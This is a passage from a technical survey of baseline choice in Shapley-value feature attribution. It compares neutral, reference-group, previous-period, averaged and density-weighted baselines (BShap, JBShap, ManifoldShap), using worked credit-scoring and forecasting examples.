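A refused applicant may care less about how their score differs from the average than about why it crossed the decision threshold. Izzo and colleagues propose a baseline whose prediction is exactly at that threshold, so the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the threshold.

Many records lie on the threshold, so they add a rule to choose among them. For a model with a single layer that rises or falls steadily with each feature:

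1. Pick a percentile p. Set each feature that raises the output to its p-th percentile, and each feature that lowers it to its (100 − p)-th.
2. Start at p = 0, where the output is lowest, and raise p.
3. Stop when the output reaches the threshold.

For the lender, the 60th percentile of debt is 6 and the 40th percentile of income is 4, which gives a score of 8. The applicant's score is 3 above the threshold. Debt contributes 4 to this difference and income contributes −1.

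The second part of this rule matters as much as the first. A debt of 9 and an income of 10 also score exactly 8. Using them as the baseline gives debt −2 and income 5, which moves the blame from debt to income. Describing the baseline only as "neutral" in a report omits the values that determine which of these two explanations results.

Izzo and colleagues tested their neutral baseline on 100 simulated datasets and on 300 records from a dataset of credit-card defaults. Of the five baselines compared, only theirs brought the model's log odds steadily to zero as features were removed. It had to end at zero, though, because the baseline is chosen to give a prediction at the threshold, and a threshold of 0.5 has log odds of zero. They also replaced the top features with averages and retrained the model to see how much its performance fell. Averaging over baselines from the data worked best on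 the simulated data, and the neutral baseline worked best on the credit-card data. They judge the two about equally good at ranking features. For networks with several layers, their method works backwards from the output and produces many baselines, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

### A relevant group

Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the reference group to fit the question. An applicant who asks "why was I refused when others were approved?" is asking for a comparison with approved applicants. In the table, changing the reference group from all applicants to approved ones raises the credit for debt from 6 to 9.2, because approved applicants have less debt.

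The comparison can mislead someone who wants to know what to change. The applicant is 9.8 points above the average approved score but needs to lose only 3, and cutting the debt by 1.5 would be enough. The approved group also depends on the model's decisions. If the lender changes the threshold, the group changes, and so do the explanations, even for applicants whose score and outcome stay the same.

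One formulation in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study draws values for absent features from records whose predictions fall in a chosen range. Of all the formulations, it concentrated credit on the fewest features and was the most sensitive to small changes in the input. The odds that reviewers called it clear were 32 per cent below average, although designers often assume that crediting fewer features makes an explanation easier to follow.

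### The previous period

If a forecast changes from one quarter to the next, the obvious baseline is the previous forecast. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes how banks can use this baseline for predicted loan losses. The features are large blocks of input: the loan portfolio, the economic scenario, the model version, business assumptions and manual adjustments. Analysts traditionally replace the blocks one at a time and record how much the forecast changes at each step, so the result depends on the order of replacement. BShap avoids this. With five blocks, it needs 30 runs in addition to the two existing forecasts, and each of those runs must work and make economic sense. If a new model can't read last year's file, Mei and Lin advise treating the model and the file as one block.

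Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, use an earlier period as the baseline for business figures. In their example, the share of successful requests to an online service drops from 71.4 to 66.7 per cent in a minute, although both of its data centres improve. The share drops because the weaker centre's traffic rises from 20 requests to 100. If we treat the two success rates as one player and the two traffic volumes as another, BShap with the earlier minute as the baseline attributes 7.6 percentage points to the rates and −12.4 to the volumes, which add up to the drop of 4.8.

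Using a previous period as the baseline hides problems that already existed then. The applicant in the table owes 8 in both years, so debt gets zero attribution and the whole change is attributed to the fall in income. If features interact, each feature's attributions for successive periods also don't add up to its attribution for the whole span. Suppose f = ab goes from (0,0) to (1,1) in January and to (2,3) in February. The monthly attributions are (0.5, 0.5) and (2,3), which add up to (2.5, 3.5), but comparing the end of February directly with the start of January gives (3,3). If a bank publishes both quarterly and annual explanations, readers will probably notice such discrepancies.

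### Features that nobody can change

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the baseline the applicant's own age. The explanation then includes only things the applicant might change, and shows why the applicant was refused compared with someone of the same age.

A baseline matched to the applicant's age also hides what the model does with age. Suppose the lender added 3 points to the score of everyone over 60. For an applicant of 65, a baseline aged 65 gives age no credit, while a baseline aged 40 gives it 3 points. The matched baseline may be right for a letter to the applicant, but an auditor looking for age discrimination needs the baseline aged 40.

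Matching the baseline to the explicand on one feature also affects the attributions to the other features. In the earlier example f = ab + c, matching on a gave b all the credit for the product. If a were age, the whole interaction with age would look like the effect of b. To avoid misleading readers, anyone reporting the explanation should therefore say which features they matched.

### Baselines that a model produces

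For text and images, even a typical value can be hard to define. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, gives the example of a film review, "plot is fun but confusing", which a language model classifies as negative. To measure the effect of "plot", one must replace it with another word. The model gives "plot is fun but brief" a 3 per cent probability of being negative, but gives "practice is fun but brief" 51 per cent. Because "practice" makes the prediction more negative than "plot" does, "plot" appears to make the review more positive. With random replacements, the model's two strongest words always ranked highest, but the ranks of "plot" and "but" were misleading for most of the sample sizes Lu tried.

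Lu's remedy is to prefer replacements that reveal nothing about the label, which in practice means giving more weight to those that leave the model uncertain. This suits the question of what a word adds compared with having no information. But a value that is uninformative alone can be decisive in combination with others, and Lu acknowledges that the condition is not sufficient. Suppose a and b are coin flips and f is 1 when they differ. Knowing only a or only b gives no information about f. Yet for the explicand (1,1), the baseline (0,0) assigns zero to both features, while the baseline (0,1) assigns −1 to a.

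Another approach is to train a generative network to produce a baseline, such as an image from a different class that otherwise resembles the explicand. This gives a precise contrast, since the attributions explain why the model predicted one class rather than the other. But the explanation then depends on a second model, and if that network changes the background as well as the object, the background gets credit too. Using a separate baseline for each explicand also makes explanations hard to compare. For example, income can count in favor of one applicant and against another with the same income, only because the network produced different baselines for them.

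### Averaging over a background sample

Many users avoid choosing a single baseline by averaging over a sample of records, as RBShap does. They still have to choose which population to sample from and how many records to draw.

If a feature's BShap attributions have a standard deviation of s across single baselines, their average over m random baselines has a standard error of s/√m. When the baselines are drawn from all applicants, the refused applicant's exact RBShap attributions are 6 for debt and 0 for income.

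| Background rows | Standard error, debt | Standard error, income |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.83 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

At SHAP's usual limit of 100 background rows, debt is clearly the more important feature, but the credit for income is about equally likely to come out positive or negative. Two analysts with different random samples could therefore tell the applicant opposite things about income. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists the background sample among the reasons repeated runs give different explanations of the same prediction. Quadrupling the sample only halves the error, so a user who needs a reliable sign for a small attribution may need thousands of rows. The standard error is easy to estimate from the separate attributions for each background row, if the software keeps them.

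Some users shrink a large table to a few cluster centres, weighted by the number of rows in each cluster. This removes most of the noise, but it changes the distribution, because each centre is an average that may match no real person. For a model with interactions, the attributions can then be stable but differ from those the full table would give.

A larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population. *RelShap* finds little reason to worry about whether the background is the training data or all the data if their distributions are similar, but warns that a substantial shift can distort the results. A lender might introduce such a shift by using applicants from before a recession as the background. A dishonest analyst can also choose the reference sample to make a sensitive feature look unimportant.

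Averaging over baselines hides how much a feature's attribution varies between them. In the applicant's RBShap explanation, income gets zero because its credits, which range from −5 compared with people who earn nothing to 5 compared with people who earn 10, average to zero. A feature the model ignores also gets zero. Reporting the spread of the attributions along with their average would distinguish the two cases.

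### What to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the one true attribution. That seems right for all the examples above, where each attribution is a correct answer to some question. Stiller and colleagues likewise recommend reporting the baseline together with the attributions. A reader needs enough detail to reconstruct the comparison:

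- the baseline values in their original units, since "zero" may mean the average after standardising
- the predictions for the explicand and the baseline, which show the size of the gap
- the reason for the comparison, and any features set equal to the explicand's
- for a background sample, its source, dates, selection rule and size, and the standard error of each attribution
- the attributions under at least one other reasonable baseline, with any changes of sign pointed out

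When two methods give different explanations, Sarpong and Commey advise first checking that both explain the same output with the same set function and baseline, and then checking how large their approximation errors are.

Most of this fits into a letter to an applicant, for example: "Your score was 11, and we refuse applications above 8. The average approved applicant scored 1.2. Your higher debt accounts for 9.2 of the 9.8-point difference, and your lower income for the other 0.6. If we instead compare you with your own record last year, your income accounts for the whole increase."

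## Does it matter that Baseline Shapley tests unrealistic inputs?

BShap runs the model on hybrid inputs, and when features are correlated, many of these inputs would almost never occur in real data. Suppose two features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.95, the explicand is (2, 2), and the baseline is (0, 0). Among records whose first value is 2, the second value averages 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the second value in the hybrid (2, 0) is about six standard deviations below that average.

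Researchers call such an input off-manifold, where the manifold is the part of the input space that real data occupy. Rozenfeld gives the example of someone under 16 with a driver's licence. The training data contain no such record, so the model's output for it may be arbitrary. The main objection to BShap is that its attributions depend on these outputs. The same objection applies to RBShap.

### Two models with the same predictions

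Suppose a lender records each applicant's debt twice, in tens of thousands of dollars. Figure a comes from the application form and figure b from a credit agency, and the two always agree. One model computes the score f = a + b, and another computes g = 11a − 9b. The scores differ by 10(a − b), which is zero for every applicant. The explicand has a = b = 3, and the baseline has a = b = 1.

| Input (a, b) | Does it occur? | f | g |
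|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), the baseline | yes | 2 | 2 |
| (3,1) | no | 4 | 24 |
| (1,3) | no | 4 | −16 |
| (3,3), the explicand | yes | 6 | 6 |

For f, BShap gives 2 to each feature, but for g it gives 22 to a and −18 to b. Testing on real applicants could not distinguish the two models. The problem remains if the figures agree only approximately. If they differed by up to 0.01 ($100), the two scores would differ by at most 0.1, but the attributions for (3,3) would differ as much as before.

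Frye and colleagues describe the general case, in which real records always satisfy some equation, such as a − b = 0. Adding a multiple of the equation's left-hand side to a model doesn't change any of its predictions on real records, so every model belongs to a large family that behaves identically on the data. Conditional Shapley gives every model in the family the same attributions, but RBShap and BShap generally do not. A model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can therefore make RBShap and BShap explanations misleading about how it treats real cases.

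### The case for staying on the data

Frye and colleagues call using a model's outputs on off-manifold inputs a "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem, especially for neural networks, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. They also reject the idea that RBShap at least measures how a model depends on each input, because randomly splicing records together is not a controlled study of that dependence.

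Their main experiment used simulated data with a known correct explanation. Each of 10,000 records had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1 per cent of records that were outliers, the first five features instead followed the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, classified every record correctly. An explanation counted as correct if the first five features had the five largest attributions. RBShap failed this test for a quarter of outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional Shapley, computed from the known distribution, made far fewer errors.

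This is good evidence against RBShap here, but the problem comes from the baselines, not from the model's behaviour off the manifold. A record that mixes readings of 0 and 1 really is an outlier, and the forest correctly flagged it. Take an outlier with 1 on the first five features and 0 on the rest, and ignore the noise. If the baseline is a normal record of all zeros, only the first five features differ from it, so BShap gives them all the credit. If the baseline is a normal record of all ones, the other fifteen features differ and share all the credit. RBShap averages the two results. If the forest treats all features alike, each of the first five gets a tenth of the gap and each of the others gets a thirtieth. Noise and the forest's random splits can reverse that ranking. A single baseline from the right group would avoid this.

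Frye and colleagues also averaged attributions over labelled data, so that each feature's average could represent its share of the model's accuracy. On the Abalone shellfish data, whose weights and lengths are closely related, RBShap gave one measurement a large negative share, as if the model would be more accurate without it. On their drug-use data, conditional Shapley closely matched the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature and retraining. RBShap is therefore a poor choice for an analyst who wants to know which features are worth collecting.

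Aas and colleagues warn that assuming that features are independent can give "very wrong" explanations even for a linear model. But they treat conditional Shapley values as the correct answer, so by "wrong" they mean different from those values. A linear model's output on a hybrid input is easy to predict from its coefficients. In the debt example, the difficulty is that the data don't determine the coefficients.

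*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) objects to unrealistic inputs because people expect an explanation to show how a model has learned to treat features as evidence. It calls explanations of normally trained neural networks "socially misaligned" because they depend on inputs unlike the training data. In the debt example, f and g fit the data equally well, so which one training produces depends on details unrelated to debt.

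### The case for testing the model everywhere

One reply uses Janzing and colleagues' distinction between real features and the numbers entered into a model. No applicant has two different debts, but the lender's program accepts (3,1) and returns a score. On this view, f and g are different models, and an explanation of the model should show the difference.

The difference can matter in practice. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores above 8, and a clerk types 3 instead of 1 on the form of an applicant who owes 1. The applicant scores 4 under model f and is accepted, but scores 24 under g and is refused. BShap's attributions of 22 and −18 would have shown the lender that g relies on two large effects nearly cancelling, so an error in one figure can change the score a lot. Conditional Shapley values computed from past records would not have shown this.

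Rozenfeld accepts that extrapolation causes problems but considers them practical ones, due to sparse data or poor extrapolation, that analysts can often at least partly fix. That seems too optimistic when a combination of feature values is impossible. More data will never include a licensed 15-year-old driver, and no fact about the world determines what the model should predict for one.

The reply is therefore strongest for combinations that could arise through errors, unusual applicants or a change in the population. For impossible combinations, BShap still describes the program correctly, but few readers of an explanation would care how the program behaves on them. Researchers still disagree. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional approach as standard, while Sarpong and Commey treat off-manifold inputs as a known failure mode that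 results from the choice of set function.

### Joint Baseline Shapley

Yeh and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the hybrid inputs but gives little weight to unrealistic ones. They start from axioms for the set function v, which may depend on both the model f and the data density p:

- Linearity: v for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their v's, and likewise for distributions.
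- Symmetry: if f, p, the explicand and the baseline are all symmetric in two features, adding either one to S gives the same value.
- Dummy: adding a feature that affects neither f nor p changes nothing.
- Null: v(∅) depends only on f(x') and p(x').
- Efficiency: v(N) − v(∅) = f(x)p(x) − f(x')p(x').
- Set relevance: v(S) depends only on f and p for inputs that have the explicand's values on S.
- Robustness: if two models differ by at most ε after multiplying the difference by p, their values of v differ by at most Tε, for some constant T.

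BShap fails the robustness axiom because it gives full weight to the model's outputs on inputs where p is tiny. Conditional Shapley fails it too. If the explicand has a very rare value on one feature, every record that matches it on that feature is also rare, and v depends entirely on the model's outputs for those records.

Only one set function satisfies all seven axioms:

v(S) = f(x_S; x') × p(x_S; x')

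Joint Baseline Shapley (JBShap) multiplies BShap's set function by the density of the hybrid input, then computes Shapley values from the product.

1. By set relevance, we can replace f and p with versions that always use the explicand's values on S, without changing v(S).
2. The new versions ignore the features in S, so by the dummy axiom v(S) equals v(∅) for these versions.
3. By the null axiom, that value depends only on the new f and p at the baseline, which are f(x_S; x') and p(x_S; x').
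4. By linearity, doubling either number doubles v(S), so v(S) is a constant times their product. Efficiency sets the constant to 1.

The fourth step depends on how one reads linearity for distributions. The paper's main text allows any non-negative weights, but its appendix requires them to add up to 1, as in a mixture of two populations. The appendix's version is more natural for probabilities, but it doesn't justify doubling p. Under that version, the set function can be any v(S) = f × (c + dp), with constants c and d, including BShap's (c = 1, d = 0). The efficiency axiom rules out all of these except JBShap's, so the theorem still holds. But uniqueness up to a constant then needs either efficiency or robustness, although Yeh and colleagues remark that it needs neither.

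The choice between BShap and the other method therefore depends on only two axioms, efficiency and robustness. If we replace the other method's efficiency axiom with the usual one, v(N) − v(∅) = f(x) − f(x'), and drop robustness, BShap is the only method that satisfies the resulting axioms. A reader who wants to know why the prediction is 6 instead of 2 has no obvious reason to accept an efficiency axiom that multiplies each prediction by a density.

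### What JBShap gives up

JBShap explains the product of prediction and density, so it lacks several of BShap's properties. In the examples below, the baseline is zero, and the features in the last three rows are independent and standard normal. The model in the second row comes from Taufiq and colleagues.

| Property lost | Example | BShap | JBShap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | f is always 1; density is 0.4 at the baseline and 0.1 at the explicand | every credit is 0 | credits add up to −0.3 |
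| Dummy | f = exp(x₁²/2), explicand (2,1) | 6.39 to x₁, 0 to x₂ | 0 to x₁, −0.06 to x₂ |
| Demand monotonicity | f = x, and x rises from 1 to 2 | credit rises from 1 to 2 | credit falls from 0.24 to 0.11 |
| Affine scale invariance | f = x at x = 1, then x in units half the size | credit stays at 1 | credit falls from 0.24 to 0.12 |

In the second row, the density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which exactly cancels the model's output, so JBShap gives all the credit to the feature the model ignores. The example is contrived, but a milder form of this problem occurs whenever predictions rise as records become rarer, as one would expect with fraud scores.

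### Experiments with JBShap

The first experiment tested robustness. Yeh and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict income, then made a second version that agreed with it on over 99 per cent of test records but responded differently to sex on unrealistic records. Switching to the second network made the credit for sex negative under BShap and RBShap, cut it by more than half under two conditional estimators, and reduced it only slightly under JBShap. The test favoured JBShap because the detector that decided which records were unrealistic also supplied JBShap's density.

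They also compared methods on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes by removing the pixels each method gave the most credit and measuring how fast a quantity fell. A lower score is better.

| Quantity measured | JBShap | BShap | Conditional (surrogate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction × density | 0.207 | 0.270 | 0.348 |
| Prediction alone | 0.549 | 0.504 | 0.556 |

JBShap did best on the product it is designed to explain, and BShap did best on the prediction. JBShap needed 74 seconds of extra training, compared with 2,976 seconds for the surrogate.

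A third test reused the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ and the explicand (3, −3, 10), for which empirical conditional Shapley gives the unused x₃ a third of the credit. With only ten rows, JBShap gave x₃ little credit relative to x₁ and x₂. But Yeh and colleagues count any ratio of x₃'s credit to theirs of zero or below as ideal, so the test doesn't penalize negative credit for x₃. Under the exact density, with a baseline of zeros, every hybrid with x₃ = 10 has almost no weight, so adding x₃ reduces the value from x₁ and x₂ to almost zero. JBShap then gives x₃ a negative credit twice as large as the positive credit for x₁ or x₂. BShap gives the correct credits of 30, 30 and 0.

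### Keeping only realistic hybrids

Taufiq and colleagues use the density only to decide which inputs to keep. Their method, ManifoldShap, is the compromise mentioned earlier that limits RBShap's average to a region Z of realistic inputs. To estimate this average, an analyst puts the explicand's values for the features in S into each background row, discards the hybrids that fall outside Z, and averages the predictions for the rest. Z can be the densest region that contains a given share of the data, such as 99.9 per cent.

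Suppose the lender's applicants are equally likely to be (1,1) or (3,3), and Z contains only these two records. The average score is 4. Setting a to 3 leaves only (3,3), with a score of 6, and setting b to 3 does the same. Each feature therefore gets 1 under both f and g, so the explanation no longer depends on which model the lender uses.

More generally, changing the model outside Z doesn't affect the attributions, and if two models differ by at most δ inside Z, their values of v differ by at most δ. Taufiq and colleagues prove that ManifoldShap uses a distribution as close as possible to RBShap's among methods that average the model's output over a distribution and have this kind of robustness. JBShap doesn't have it, because the model's output could change without limit in a region with little probability.

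ManifoldShap's attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction within Z. The method guarantees the dummy property only if Z is a box, meaning that each feature's allowed range doesn't depend on the other features. Z is rarely a box when the features are correlated. The explicand must also lie in Z. If Z holds 99.9 per cent of the data, the method can't explain one record in a thousand, and these unusual records may be the ones people most want explained.

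In the main simulation, two normal features had a correlation of 0.85 and the model used only x₁. Taufiq and colleagues explained 500 records before and after adding 5x₂ to the model outside the 99.9 per cent region. Before the change, x₂ got more credit than x₁ in none of the records under RBShap, 4 per cent under ManifoldShap and over 30 per cent under conditional Shapley. After the change, the share rose to over 50 per cent under RBShap but only about 10 per cent under ManifoldShap.

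These results show that ManifoldShap is stable, but whether it is more accurate depends on the question being asked. The test used the RBShap attribution for the original model as the correct answer. However, the altered model uses x₂ outside the region, and anyone who accepts Janzing and colleagues' reply would want the explanation to reflect that.

On the COMPAS data and US community crime data, the models used only race on realistic records and behaved differently on unrealistic ones. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most records. RBShap, conditional Shapley and an averaged version of JBShap more often gave the top rank to one of two added columns, which the models ignored on realistic records.

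ManifoldShap's advantage over conditional Shapley shrinks as features become more correlated. At a correlation of 0.99, the realistic region, Z, is a thin strip, and the two methods gave similar credit to an unused feature. The result also depends on how much of the data Z contains. In another simulation, where one feature followed a sine wave of the other, ManifoldShap's credit for the unused feature stayed near zero when Z contained at least 85 per cent of the data, but not when it contained 80 per cent.

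### Does the sparsity problem return?

Both methods need a density, which an analyst has to estimate from the same limited table that caused trouble for conditional Shapley. In the worst case, an overfitted density puts a narrow peak on each row of the table and almost nothing in between. Every true hybrid for the explicand (3, −3, 10) then looks impossible, and the result is an equal split again.

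- Under JBShap, v is zero except for the empty and full sets. Every feature is equally likely to come first or last, so all three get the same credit.
- Under ManifoldShap, setting any feature to the explicand's value leaves only inputs close to the explicand itself, so each feature gets about 20, as with exact matching.

A smoother density avoids this, but the analyst must then choose how much to smooth, as with the near matches in the diabetes study. If ManifoldShap's density is so smooth that Z includes everything, the method becomes RBShap.

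The problem is still milder than for conditional Shapley. An analyst needs one joint density instead of a separate conditional distribution for every set of features, and ManifoldShap requires only a yes-or-no decision about each hybrid. When Taufiq and colleagues trained the density model for longer in a simulation with 50 features, the error in the density fell from 395 to 64. ManifoldShap ranked the right feature first for 78 to 81 per cent of records throughout, close to the 81 per cent it reached with the exact density. The averaged version of JBShap ranked the right feature first for only 10 to 18 per cent.

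That experiment varied the training time, not the number of records, so it doesn't show how ManifoldShap performs with little data. The mean squared error of kernel density estimation, one of the methods Taufiq and colleagues suggest, shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)) for n records and d features. Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as many records with one feature, 11 times as many with ten, and nearly 12,000 times as many with 50. For the diabetes data, which has ten features, that would mean about 5,000 patients instead of 442.

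Hybrid images quickly become unrealistic as more pixels are replaced with baseline values. In the ImageNet experiment, Yeh and colleagues found that JBShap's v was so small for incomplete images that they set it to zero unless at least 80 per cent of the pixels were present. A pixel's credit therefore came almost entirely from orders in which it was among the last fifth to be added.

When the unrealistic hybrids come from a few closely linked features, a simpler remedy works without a density. Aas and colleagues suggest summing the attributions of dependent features and reporting only the total. For the two debt figures, the total is 2 + 2 = 4 under f and 22 − 18 = 4 under g. An analyst can also treat the group as a single player from the start, as Mei and Lin advise for loan forecasts whose inputs only work together. BShap then never runs the model on (3,1) or (1,3), and debt gets an attribution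 of 4 under both models. The explanation no longer shows how each model divides its reliance between the two figures, but both figures describe the same debt.
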